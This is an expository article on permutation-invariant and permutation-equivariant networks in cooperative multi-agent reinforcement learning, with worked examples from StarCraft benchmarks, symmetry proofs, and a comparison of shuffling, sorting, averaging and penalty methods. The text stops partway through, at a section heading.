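# Permutation-invariant and permutation-equivariant networks in multi-agent reinforcement learning

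## Agents, entities and the number of orderings

Permutation-invariant and permutation-equivariant networks are neural networks that treat a list of inputs as a set. Reordering the list does not change the output of an invariant network. An equivariant network produces one output per item, and reordering the items reorders the outputs in the same way. Researchers use both in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several decision-makers learn by trial and error in a shared environment, because much of the input consists of lists of allies, enemies and objects. A computer has to store each list in some order, but the order usually carries no information about the world. An ordinary network's output still depends on the order, so reordering the list can change the decision even when the scene is the same.

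### Agents, values and teams

An agent is one of the decision-makers. At each time step it receives an observation, a vector of numbers describing what it can see, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The action value Q(o, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a after observing o and then follows its policy, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Value-based methods learn Q and have the agent take the action with the highest value.

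The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a finite set of agents, a set of hidden states, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agents' joint action, an observation function gives the probability of their next observations, and a single reward function gives the whole team the same reward. No agent sees the state, so remembering past observations and actions usually helps. In practice, a recurrent layer stores this history as the network processes one observation at a time, so researchers working on the ordering problem often write Q(o, a) and leave the history implicit.

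Finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which means it takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. Most methods make learning easier through centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, normally in a simulator, the algorithm may use the global state and every agent's observations. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato says the term has no formal definition, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available during learning but not when the agents act.

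Parameter sharing falls under that broad reading. All agents use the same network weights, so each agent's experience trains the network for all of them. To let agents behave differently, designers often add an agent ID to the input, typically a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the agent's own position. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) uses one policy network to drive simulated cars with identical dynamics, and adds a one-hot vehicle index so that each car can act differently. Sharing can in principle rule out some good joint behavior, but no such loss appeared in those simulations.

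A team reward does not measure how much each agent contributed. VDN (value decomposition networks) approximates the team's action value as the sum of the agents' individual values, Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ, and trains that sum against the team reward. QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network whose weights depend on the global state and cannot be negative, so Q_tot never falls when one agent's value rises. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, under this condition, the team's best joint action consists of each agent's own best action. The agents can therefore act independently after training, without the mixing network.

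### Five marines against six

Much of the evidence on ordering comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) proposed as a common benchmark. A separate learning agent controls each allied unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. On the map 5m_vs_6m, five allied marines fight six enemy marines.

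Each marine sees units up to a distance of 9 and can shoot up to a distance of 6. For every living unit in sight, its observation contains the distance, the relative x and y coordinates, the health, the shield and the unit type. The last two carry no information on this map, since every unit is a marine and marines have no shields. Each agent has twelve actions: four moves, stop, a no-op that only dead units take, and attack[enemy_id] for each of the six enemies. The five agents therefore have 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions, but the factorization in VDN and QMIX lets the team find the best one by taking five separate maxima, each over twelve numbers.

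The default reward counts the damage dealt, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, scaled so that a battle yields at most about 20. Outnumbered marines have to concentrate their fire without wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die anyway. A scripted rule that sends the whole team against the closest enemy won no battles on this map, while Samvelyan and colleagues measured a median win rate of 70% for both VDN and QMIX in 2019.

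An entity is anything that an agent observes separately, with its own feature vector. *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2023) treats the observation as entity-factored, meaning split into m such vectors x₁, …, x_m. For one of the five marines, m is 11, counting itself, four allies and six enemies. Allies and enemies play different roles, so it makes sense to reorder each group only within itself. Even so, there are 4! × 6! = 17,280 ways to write down the same battlefield state.

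Throughout a SMAC battle, standard VDN and QMIX networks receive the units in these lists sorted by a fixed index. A unit in the same situation can have a different index in another battle. For example, the badly wounded enemy on the left may be number 2 in one battle and number 5 in another. How often this happens depends on the benchmark. In SMAC, every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same places. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed how predictable this makes the battles by training policies that observed only the time step and the agent ID. These policies still did well on many maps, though 5m_vs_6m was one of only four on which such a policy never became good.

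SMACv2, the replacement for SMAC, draws unit types and starting positions at random for each battle and uses the game's own sight and attack ranges instead of SMAC's uniform ones. The policies without observations failed on every SMACv2 map. Enemy number 3 can now start almost anywhere and belong to any of three types, so agents can infer little about it from its number. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses SMACv2, including a five-against-five map on which each agent observes 82 numbers and chooses among 11 actions. Each unit on that map is a marine with probability 0.45, a heavier marauder with probability 0.45, or a medivac, a flying healer, with probability 0.1.

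### Invariance and equivariance

Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025) give compact definitions in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Let x = (x₁, …, x_m) be a list, σ a permutation of its m positions, and σ·x the reordered list.

- A function f is permutation-invariant if f(σ·x) = f(x) for every σ.
- A function f that returns one output per entity is permutation-equivariant if f(σ·x) = σ·f(x) for every σ.

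A marine's action values need both permutation invariance and permutation equivariance. Suppose a marine sees three enemies. A is nearly dead, B is healthy and close, and C is healthy and at the edge of range. The values below are invented, and both columns describe the same moment in the battle.

| Action | Value when the list is A, B, C | Value when the list is C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Move north | 1.0 | 1.0 |
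| Attack enemy 1 | 4.0 (A) | 0.5 (C) |
| Attack enemy 2 | 2.5 (B) | 4.0 (A) |
| Attack enemy 3 | 0.5 (C) | 2.5 (B) |

Moving north leads to the same place however the enemies are numbered, so its value must stay at 1.0. But the number in "attack enemy 1" refers to a position in the list. After the reordering, that action means shooting C, so its value must be the one that attacking C had before. If all the network's outputs were invariant, "attack enemy 1" would keep the value 4.0 and the marine would fire at the wrong target.

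Hao and colleagues combine the two demands in one condition. With the outputs split into a group of moves and a group of attacks, a reordering σ of the enemies must give

Q(σ·o) = (Q_move(o), σ·Q_attack(o)).

Stop and no-op are grouped with the moves. Reordering the four allies should not change any of the marine's twelve values, since none of its actions targets an ally. A medivac, however, heals allies by number, so its healing values must be reordered in the same way as the allies. Whether a task has these symmetries depends on its rewards and dynamics as well as its observations.

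### What a slot-based network has to learn

The usual way to feed entities to a network is to concatenate their features in a fixed order and pass the long vector to a fully connected layer. In such a slot-based network each position in the list, or slot, has its own weights. If every entity has d features and the layer has h outputs, the layer computes (leaving out a constant term)

z = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_mW_m,

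where W_j is a d × h matrix that belongs to slot j, whichever entity happens to be there. Exchanging the entities in slots 1 and 2 gives a new result z′, and the difference is

z′ − z = (x₂W₁ + x₁W₂) − (x₁W₁ + x₂W₂) = (x₁ − x₂)(W₂ − W₁).

This is zero for every possible pair of entities only if W₁ = W₂. Random initialization makes the matrices different, and ordinary training has no rule that makes them equal. Later layers can compensate, since a large enough network can approximate a symmetric function of a concatenated list, but the network has to learn the symmetry from data.

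The gradient shows why that discovery is slow. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W_j is x_j, as a column, times the gradient with respect to z, so features in slot 2 change only W₂ among the input matrices. Suppose training has taught the network that a nearly dead enemy in slot 2 deserves attention. When a nearly dead enemy appears in slot 5, its features pass through W₅, which those earlier examples adjusted only according to whatever was in slot 5 at the time.

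The output layer has the same problem. It computes the value of "attack enemy j" as the dot product of the network's last hidden vector and a weight vector used only for that action. On 5m_vs_6m, the network must therefore learn separately for each of the six enemies that the features in an enemy's slot affect the value of attacking that enemy. Using one matrix for all slots would remove the dependence on order but limit what the layer can express.

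Slot-based networks also grow with the length of the list. The input layer has m × d × h weights, and a network built for six enemies has no weights for a seventh. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in a centralized policy that concatenates the observations of all N agents. Its input is N times as long as one agent's, and it has to learn separately for each agent's block of numbers that, say, the first two are a position. Slot-based networks are still common. For each simulated car, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* feeds the relative positions, speeds and lanes of all the other vehicles directly into fully connected layers.

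### Counting the orderings

Hao and colleagues measure how much redundancy there is to remove in a toy problem where each entity has a single feature that takes one of k = 30 values. An ordered list of m entities can therefore take kᵐ forms.

To count unordered lists, note that such a list is fully described by how many entities take each value, that is, by k non-negative whole numbers that add up to m. Draw the m entities as stars and put k − 1 bars between the groups, so that the stars before the first bar have value 1, those between the first and second bars have value 2, and so on. Every arrangement of m stars and k − 1 bars corresponds to exactly one unordered list. There are k + m − 1 places in the row, and choosing which m of them hold stars fixes the arrangement, so the number of unordered lists is

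C(k + m − 1, m) = (k + m − 1)! / (m! (k − 1)!).

For two entities this gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465, which is 435 pairs of different values plus 30 pairs of equal values.

| Entities m | Ordered lists | Unordered lists | Unordered / ordered | 1/m! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 465 | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 27,000 | 4,960 | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 810,000 | 40,920 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 24,300,000 | 278,256 | 1.1% | 0.8% |

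Hao and colleagues describe the reduction as a factor of 1/m!, and the last two columns show that this is close but a little too generous. A list of m different entities has m! orderings, but a list with repeats has fewer: the pair (7, 7) has only one. Dividing the two formulas gives the exact ratio,

(1/m!) × (1 + 1/k)(1 + 2/k) … (1 + (m − 1)/k).

With k = 30 and m = 5, the extra product is about 1.37. It approaches 1 as k grows, so 1/m! is a very good approximation for finely measured features such as coordinates, where two enemies almost never match exactly.

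Repeats do occur in SMAC, for a different reason. A marine receives no features for units that are dead or out of sight, so their entries are identical. With three of the six enemies in view, the enemy list has 6!/3! = 120 distinct orderings instead of 720.

The number of unordered lists still grows quickly after the division by m!. For a fixed number of entities, it rises roughly as kᵐ/m!, and each added feature multiplies k. Giving each of the five entities a second feature with 30 levels raises k to 900 and the number of unordered lists from 278,256 to about 5 trillion. Adding entities also increases the number. Ten entities with the original 30 values form about 636 million unordered lists, against 590 trillion ordered ones. The growth in m slows from exponential to polynomial only when entities far outnumber the possible feature values, and with k = 30 that polynomial has degree 29.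 Hao and colleagues present the symmetry as a way to break the curse of dimensionality, the explosive growth of the state space with the number of agents. Their counts support the more modest claim that the saving becomes very large as teams grow, although the reduced space keeps growing too.

The number of possible inputs also does not translate directly into training time. A policy visits only a small part of the input space, and even a slot-based network generalizes to some extent across similar inputs. The 17,280 orderings of a marine's view are therefore an upper limit on the redundancy in that observation, and how much faster a symmetric network learns has to be measured in experiments.

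## When relabelling the agents changes nothing

A symmetric network saves training data only if relabelling the agents leaves the task's rewards and dynamics unchanged. A designer can build the symmetry into a network for any task, but the architecture cannot make the task itself symmetric. If the task lacks the symmetry, the network has to give the same value to situations that should have different values.

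*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the reward r(a₁, a₂) = a₁. The agents share a reward but are not interchangeable, because only agent 1's choice affects it. A value network whose output does not depend on the order of the agents must give the joint actions (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same value, although their true values are 1 and 0. If both occur equally often, predicting 0.5 for each minimizes the squared error, so further training cannot remove the error that remains.

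### The condition on rewards and transitions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for N cooperating agents, each with its own state and action. Let s = (s₁, …, s_N) be the joint state, a = (a₁, …, a_N) the joint action, and σ a permutation that reorders both lists in the same way. The problem is symmetric if, for every σ,

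r(σ·s, σ·a) = r(s, a) and P(σ·s′ | σ·s, σ·a) = P(s′ | s, a),

where r is the team reward and P the probability of the next joint state s′. The reward and the next configuration then depend on which states and actions occur, and not on which agent has them.

Under the battle rules of 5m_vs_6m, the five marines meet this condition because they are identical units and the reward is the same whichever of them deals the damage. SMAC starts each marine in the same place every time, but the condition concerns only what follows from a given state. Wang and Lawry likewise treat the distribution of starting states as relevant only when comparing expected returns over whole episodes. If agents have partial views, the observation function must meet the same condition as the rewards and transitions.

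### Why the optimal values inherit the symmetry

The team's action value under optimal play, Q*(s, a), solves the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

and nothing else does. When γ is below 1, putting two candidate functions through the right-hand side shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ, so two different solutions cannot both stay fixed. Li and colleagues build their proof on this uniqueness.

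1. Pick any σ and define a relabelled function Q̃(s, a) = Q*(σ·s, σ·a).
2. Write the Bellman equation for Q* at the point (σ·s, σ·a). Since σ is one-to-one, every possible next state equals σ·s′ for exactly one s′, and every joint action equals σ·a′ for exactly one a′. The sum and the maximum can therefore run over s′ and a′ instead:
 Q̃(s, a) = r(σ·s, σ·a) + γ Σ_s′ P(σ·s′ | σ·s, σ·a) max_a′ Q*(σ·s′, σ·a′).
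3. Use the symmetry condition to remove σ from r and P, and the definition of Q̃ to remove it from the last term:
 Q̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q̃(s′, a′).
4. This is the original equation, so Q̃ solves it too. Since the solution is unique, Q*(σ·s, σ·a) = Q*(s, a).

If a is a best joint action in s, then σ·a is a best joint action in σ·s, so a policy that picks at random among all the best joint actions is symmetric. At least one optimal joint policy is therefore symmetric, though others may not be. Agents that choose independently may be unable to carry out this random policy, which becomes a problem when identical agents have to act differently.

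A second part of the proof matters more for training, because a value network usually estimates the value of the current policy, not the optimal one. If the current policy is symmetric, its expected reward over one step is symmetric. By induction, so is its value over k steps, and so is the limit as k grows. A symmetric value network can therefore be exactly right about any policy that treats the agents alike, even a bad one. The argument no longer applies if agent IDs have made the agents behave differently.

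An agent's value does not change when the other agents swap states, so it depends only on the agent's own state and on how many of the others are in each state. Li and colleagues use this property in a learning algorithm and prove that it converges.

The proof requires only that σ be one-to-one on states and joint actions and satisfy the condition. It therefore also covers relabelling the enemies, which reorders their entries in the state and renumbers the attack actions to match. *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bousias, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues, 2025) proves a counterpart for robot swarms that also applies to other transformations, such as rotations. If the objective is invariant, the dynamics are equivariant and the transformation preserves which robots are neighbours, then the optimal policy is equivariant. The paper notes that identical robots always have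 the permutation symmetry, whereas most dynamical systems have few geometric symmetries or none. Designers can thus rely on relabelling in many tasks where rotating the scene would change the answer.

### Three lists with an arbitrary order

On 5m_vs_6m, an arbitrary order enters in three places.

| List | Orderings | What a reordering should do |
|---|---|---|
| Allies and enemies in one marine's observation | 4! × 6! = 17,280 | Leave the move values alone |
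| The five marines in a joint input | 5! = 120 | Leave the team's value alone |
| One marine's attack actions | 6! = 720, fixed by the order of the enemies | Move each value with its enemy |

The joint input goes to a centralized critic, a value network that takes all agents' observations and is used only in training. MADDPG, a widely used method, gives its critic all observations and actions in one vector. As Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) point out in *PIC*, an ordinary critic for four identical agents can return 4! = 24 different values for a single state, depending on the order in which the agents are listed. Any reordering must keep each agent's observation paired with its action, since separating them would describe a different event.

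Removing order dependence from one list does not remove it from the others. Park, Seong and Ko (2025), in *SPECTra*, note that the order-free agent network of Hao and colleagues stays order-free when VDN adds up the agents' values, but that the full system loses the property with QMIX, whose ordinary mixing network depends on the order of the agents. The action list sometimes needs no treatment. In the particle tasks that Liu and colleagues use, an agent can only push itself in one of four directions or do nothing, so no action targets another entity.

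### Symmetry within groups

The number 17,280 is far below the 11! = 39,916,800 ways of ordering all eleven units. The ratio is 2,310, the number of ways to divide eleven places among the agent itself, four allies and six enemies. If the features did not mark a unit's side, a network invariant to all 11! orderings would give the same output after a dying ally and a healthy enemy swapped features. Park and colleagues avoid this with separate embedding layers for the features of the agent itself, its allies and its enemies.

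Li and colleagues note that in a heterogeneous team the invariance holds within each group of identical agents. On the SMAC map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three stalkers (ranged units) and five zealots (melee units) face three stalkers and six zealots. The other units in one stalker's view can be listed in 2! × 5! × 3! × 6! = 1,036,800 orders if each type on each team keeps its own block of the list.

If each unit's features include its type, the designer can drop the fixed blocks and list the allies in any order and the enemies in any order. The view then has 7! × 9!, or about 1.8 billion, orderings. Ignoring all of them saves no more than ignoring the orderings within blocks, because a list with fixed blocks never contains the extra ones. But dropping the blocks lets one network process teams of varying composition, which SMACv2 requires.

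Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to a critic. Their plain invariant critic models every pair of agents the same way, although two fast agents interact differently from a fast agent and a slow one. They add a group attribute to each agent's features, a vector of two numbers learned along with the weights.

One experiment tested a permutation-invariant critic that also received an attribute for each agent. Half the agents were small and fast, and the other half were big and slow. The agents had to cover landmarks, and a collision between a small agent and a big one brought a large penalty. With 16 agents, the average reward rose from −3,410 for an ordinary critic to −1,826, and with 30 agents it rose from −12,944 to −6,293. With eight agents, the published figures for the two critics are exactly the same, possibly because of a copying error. The ordinary critic had neither the symmetry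 nor the attribute, so the gains reflect the combined effect of both.

### Labels as features

Attaching labels works in general because any order-dependent function f(x₁, …, x_m) can be written as a symmetric function of labelled items. We replace each xᵢ with the pair (i, xᵢ) and define F as the function that sorts the pairs by label, removes the labels, and applies f. Shuffling the pairs does not change the result, because each label stays with its features and sorting restores the original order. So F is permutation-invariant and equals f on the original list. In the two-agent example, F adds up the actions of all agents labelled 1, which gives r = a₁.

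A symmetric architecture that can represent every symmetric function loses no expressive power once its inputs include agent labels. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a matching result for policies. One shared policy can reproduce a different optimal policy for each agent if no two agents can ever receive the same observation, and adding an agent ID to the observation guarantees this.

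Labels do cost sharing. Take again five entities with a single feature that has 30 possible values:

| Labels | Distinct inputs after removing order |
|---|---|
| None | 278,256 |
| Type (two of one type, three of another) | 465 × 4,960 = 2,306,400 |
| Individual ID | 30⁵ = 24,300,000 |

With individual IDs, the network is still invariant to the order of the pairs, but "entity 1 is wounded and entity 2 is healthy" and the reverse are now different inputs, so the whole reduction is lost. All entities still share the same weights, so what the network learns about one can carry over to another if it learns to ignore the ID.

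In practice, adding an ID may also separate the agents less than the proof allows. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a one-hot ID only adds an agent-specific vector to the first hidden layer, which slightly changes what the observation produces there. The designer cannot easily control how much the agents share, and the input grows with the number of agents. Type labels are therefore the better default where types explain the differences between agents, with individual IDs for the remaining cases.

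### Inputs and actions must be free of order too

A symmetric architecture can still receive inputs that depend on the numbering. Park and colleagues list three requirements for the interface between the environment and the network:

- The agent's own features have a fixed place, so that reordering the others never changes how the agent represents itself.
- Every action either concerns the agent itself, such as a move, or targets one other entity, such as an attack.
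- The network masks entities that the agent cannot see, meaning that it leaves them out of the calculation.

Masking matters because SMAC represents an unseen unit as a row of zeros, and zero is also a valid distance or coordinate. Anything that refers to an entity by number must also be updated when the entities are reordered. For example, QMIX agents also receive their previous action as input. If that action was "attack enemy 3", it must be renumbered when enemy 3 moves to another place in the list.

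The action list is also a problem in mixed teams, because the same output can mean an attack for a marine and healing for a medivac. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a task with two groups of agents in which sharing a policy without distinguishing what the actions mean is suboptimal, and the loss grows exponentially with the number of agents.

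### Defining heterogeneity through symmetry

So far, the designer has decided which agents count as the same. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a checklist of five kinds of difference: in observations, in objectives, in policies, and two in transitions. Two agents differ in objective, for instance, if their reward functions disagree for some state and action. Wang and Lawry replace the checklist with a single test. They consider transformations that permute the agents and translate states, actions and observations to match. Such a transformation g is a policy-evaluation symmetry if

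V^(g·π) = g·V^π for every decentralized policy π,

where V^π lists every agent's value in every state and history. In words, transforming a policy and then evaluating it gives the same result as evaluating it first and then transforming the values. Two agents have the same structural type if some such g maps one to the other.

The test covers all policies, so it does not depend on what a particular team has learned. Five marines have the same type even if training has made one of them the decoy. Wang and Lawry prove that unchanged transitions, observations and rewards are sufficient for this symmetry but not necessary. In their counterexample, exchanging two agents changes some transition probabilities, but the expected next reward and the distribution of the next observations stay the same, as does the value of every policy. The stricter condition is easier to check because it applies directly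 to the model's components rather than to all possible policies.

A fully permutation-invariant critic, however, is justified only if every reordering of the agents is a symmetry, which is a stronger requirement than the agents having a single type. Suppose a team earns 1 when agents 1, 2 and 3 play (A, B, C), (C, A, B) or (B, C, A), and 0 otherwise, and that the actions keep their meaning when the agents are relabelled. The rotation 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 preserves the reward, and repeating it takes any agent to any other, so all three agents have one type. But exchanging agents 1 and 2 turns (A, B, C) into (B, A, C), which earns 0, and a fully permutation-invariant critic would give both the same value.

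## Shuffling, sorting, averaging and penalties as substitutes for a symmetric network

A designer can keep an ordinary slot-based network and handle the ordering outside the architecture. Four common ways are to train the network on shuffled copies of its data, sort every list before the network reads it, average the outputs over all orders, and add a penalty to the loss when the outputs change with the order. Sorting and averaging make the result symmetric for any weights, apart from ties in the sorting. Shuffling and penalties only encourage symmetry during training.

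A network without any such treatment can fail badly on a reordered input. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, trained a small network to swing up a pole on a cart using five sensor readings. Its average score fell from 593 to 38 when they shuffled the readings. This case is extreme because the readings measure different quantities, such as position and angular speed, whereas the enemies in a list are all of the same kind.

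### Training on shuffled copies

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Augmentation*, developed the shuffling method for MADDPG, which stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them. A stored step holds every agent's observation, action, reward and next observation. If two agents are interchangeable, exchanging their entries in all four lists gives another valid step, and the simulator does not have to run again:

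(o, a, r, o′) → (σ·o, σ·a, σ·r, σ·o′).

Here too, the permutation σ may reorder agents only within a group of identical ones. With two identical agents on each of two opposing teams, there are 2! × 2! = 4 orderings, so each recorded step provides three additional samples. Each agent in MADDPG has its own critic, so swapping identical agents also lets agent 1's critic learn from agent 2's experience.

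After each ordinary update, the method makes E extra updates on shuffled copies. Ye and colleagues varied E in cooperative navigation, where three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, and ran at least ten random seeds per setting.

| Extra updates E | Average reward | Seconds per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.851 | 103 |
| 3 | −2.704 | 127 |
| 15 | −2.656 | 202 |
| 31 | −2.854 | 300 |

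(Another table in the paper gives −2.07 for E = 3, apparently with two digits exchanged.) The gain is modest, about 5% at E = 3, and it disappears at E = 31. On a second task, in which three drones serve as mobile base stations, MADDPG with shuffling reached plain MADDPG's final reward in a quarter of the time. Control runs with the same number of updates but no shuffling learned about as fast for the first 10,000 episodes but finished below plain MADDPG, possibly because the networks had overfitted to the stored steps. The extra updates alone therefore do not explain the improvement from shuffling.

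*MASkillBlender* by Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026), which trains teams of simulated humanoid robots, reports much larger gains. It uses MAPPO, a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that adds a centralized critic. Like PPO, MAPPO learns only from steps that the current policy has just collected. Training uses each step in every ordering of the robots, two for a pair and six for three. With shuffling, the success rate rose from 6% to 100% when two robots carried a box, from 76% to 86% when they pushed a heavy one, and from 86% to 100% when three robots walked to assigned targets. Each figure comes from 50 attempts by the best policy from two training runs, so bad luck in training could account for much of the gap on the carrying task.

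A proof in the same paper helps explain the gain. All the robots share one policy, and each acts on its own observation, so the probability of a joint action is the product π(a₁|o₁) × … × π(a_N|o_N), which does not depend on the order of the robots. The advantage, which measures how much better a joint action is than the policy's average, does not depend on their order either. A shuffled copy therefore produces exactly the same policy gradient as the original. The copies can help only through the centralized critic, a fully connected network that reads the joint state and has at most six orderings to learn.

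The problem is harder for the agents' own networks in SMAC, because each takes long lists of allies and enemies as input. Hao and colleagues added shuffling to QMIX and VDN. For every training sample, they reordered the allies and enemies at random, renumbered the attack actions to match, and made extra updates on the reordered samples. Shuffling improved both methods on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, although learning was unstable. Performance collapsed on the other three maps, 5m_vs_6m, 8m_vs_9m and 6h_vs_8z (six ranged hydralisks against eight melee zealots).

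Hao and colleagues attribute the one success largely to the many additional parameter updates, and the collapses to the difficulty of teaching an ordinary network to give the same output for differently ordered inputs. The number of orderings cannot fully explain the results, because it is the same on 8m_vs_9m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where each unit has seven allies and nine enemies, yet shuffling failed on one map and helped on the other. Tang and Ha expect training on shuffled inputs to produce only a "quasi" invariance even when it works, since the network needs enough capacity to memorize all the patterns.

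### Sorting the entities

Sorting the entities by a fixed rule gives the network the same input whatever order they arrived in, as long as no two different entities tie. The attack actions have to follow the sorted order.

Hao and colleagues tested the obvious sorting rule for SMAC, which sorts by unit type and then by distance from the observing agent. SORT-QMIX and SORT-VDN, which use this rule, did slightly better than plain QMIX and VDN on 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and worse on 8m_vs_9m and 6h_vs_8z.

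The difficulty arises when two entities change rank. Suppose that a nearly dead enemy with health 0.1 stands at distance 4.00, and a healthy one with health 1.0 at distance 4.01. Let the first layer multiply health by 2.0 in slot 1 and by 0.5 in slot 2, and ignore all other features. The layer computes

0.1 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.70.

If the healthy enemy now moves a hair closer than the other, the two exchange slots, and the result becomes

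1.0 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.05.

The battlefield has hardly changed, but the rest of the network receives a very different number. Units move all the time, so this can happen often. Hao and colleagues explain that the same features then pass through different weight matrices at different moments, which can make learning unstable.

The jump disappears only if the network gives the same output for both orders whenever the two distances are equal. With sorting, the network therefore still has to learn symmetry under reorderings of tied entities, but not under all reorderings. Choosing another key only changes which entities tie, because any continuous key that maps several features to one number must give some different entities the same number.

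### Averaging over all orderings

Averaging applies the ordinary network f to every ordering of the input and takes the mean of the results:

f̄(x) = (1/m!) Σ_σ f(σ·x).

For outputs that should follow the entities, such as attack values, each result first has to go back into the original order:

f̄(x) = (1/m!) Σ_σ σ⁻¹·f(σ·x).

This operation is called orbit averaging because the orbit of an input is the set of all its reorderings. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (Duan, Ma and Deng, 2023) applies it to networks that predict the equilibria of games. *Janossy Pooling* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) uses the invariant version as the basis of a general framework for networks that process sets.

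The result is exactly symmetric, and *PEAR* (2026), on multi-agent debate, gives the same short argument. If the input is τ·x instead of x, for any permutation τ, the terms of the first sum become f(στ·x). As σ runs through all m! permutations, so does στ, taking each value exactly once. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so f̄(τ·x) = f̄(x). In the second formula, writing ρ for στ gives σ⁻¹ = τρ⁻¹. The factor τ then comes out of the sum, so f̄(τ·x) = τ·f̄(x).

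Averaging also does not reduce expressive power. If f is already symmetric, all m! terms are equal and f̄ = f. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) points out that any permutation-invariant function can therefore be written in this form.

Averaging over orderings can also improve accuracy. *EquiTabPFN* (2025), which concerns predictions from tabular data, proves that averaging never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex and does not depend on the order, and all orderings are equally likely in the data. Suppose the true value of a state is 4, and a critic returns 3.0 for one order of two agents and 4.4 for the other. The squared errors are 1.00 and 0.16, or 0.58 on average. The averaged output is 3.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The guarantee covers prediction errors like this one, but not the reward that a policy earns when it picks actions by their averaged values.

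The obstacle is the m! evaluations. One marine on 5m_vs_6m would need 17,280 passes through its network for a single decision, and the whole team 86,400 per time step. On 8m_vs_9m, one marine would need about 1.8 billion. Murphy and colleagues consider three ways to reduce the work:

- Use one standard ordering, which is the sorting method again.
- Average over a random sample of orderings. The output then still depends somewhat on the order, and on which orderings the sample happens to contain.
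- Apply f only to small groups of k entities and average over those. With k = 2 and eleven entities there are 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs, but the average can then capture only what depends on entities two at a time.

Full averaging is practical for very short lists. Deep Coordination Graph and its successor CASEC learn a joint payoff for each pair of agents. According to Hao and colleagues, they feed the pair's observations to the network in both orders and average the two results. This doubles the number of evaluations.

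It also matters where in the network the averaging takes place. Over all orderings, each entity occupies each slot equally often. If the designer averages directly after a slot-based first layer, the result is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_m) W̄,

where W̄ is the mean of the m slot matrices. No one has to compute m! terms for this, but the layer now has one shared matrix, and the differences between the slots no longer have any effect. Averaging at the end of the network keeps more of its flexibility, since the nonlinear layers process each ordering before the results merge.

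### Penalizing order sensitivity

A penalty needs only one extra pass through the network. For each batch of data, the training program draws a random permutation σ and adds to the usual loss

λ ‖σ⁻¹·f(σ·x) − f(x)‖²,

where the weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero when the outputs follow the reordering exactly.

*ESP* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses such a term to repair a weakness of data augmentation in methods like PPO. PPO multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old policy that collected the data. For a transformed copy, the numerator is the probability of the transformed action in the transformed state, while the denominator is still the probability of the original action in the original state. An untrained network can give the two very different probabilities, so the ratio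 can become arbitrarily large. The humanoid policies avoid this problem because their joint probability does not depend on the order of the robots.

The experiments in *ESP* use rotations and reflections of the scene instead of reorderings, but the penalty works the same way. Combined with augmented data, the penalty raised MAPPO's reward in cooperative navigation from −127.0 to −110.2 after three million steps, averaged over ten seeds. In a drone task, it performed about as well as a network with the symmetry built in. With MADDPG, the reward after 500,000 steps rose with the penalty weight up to 0.5 and fell beyond that, but the weight made little difference after three million steps.

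Soft methods also suit tasks where the symmetry is only approximate. *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies data augmentation with a probability that starts at the task's estimated degree of symmetry and decays during training. The network can thus use the symmetry early and depend less on the slightly wrong augmented samples later.

### When the agents all act alike

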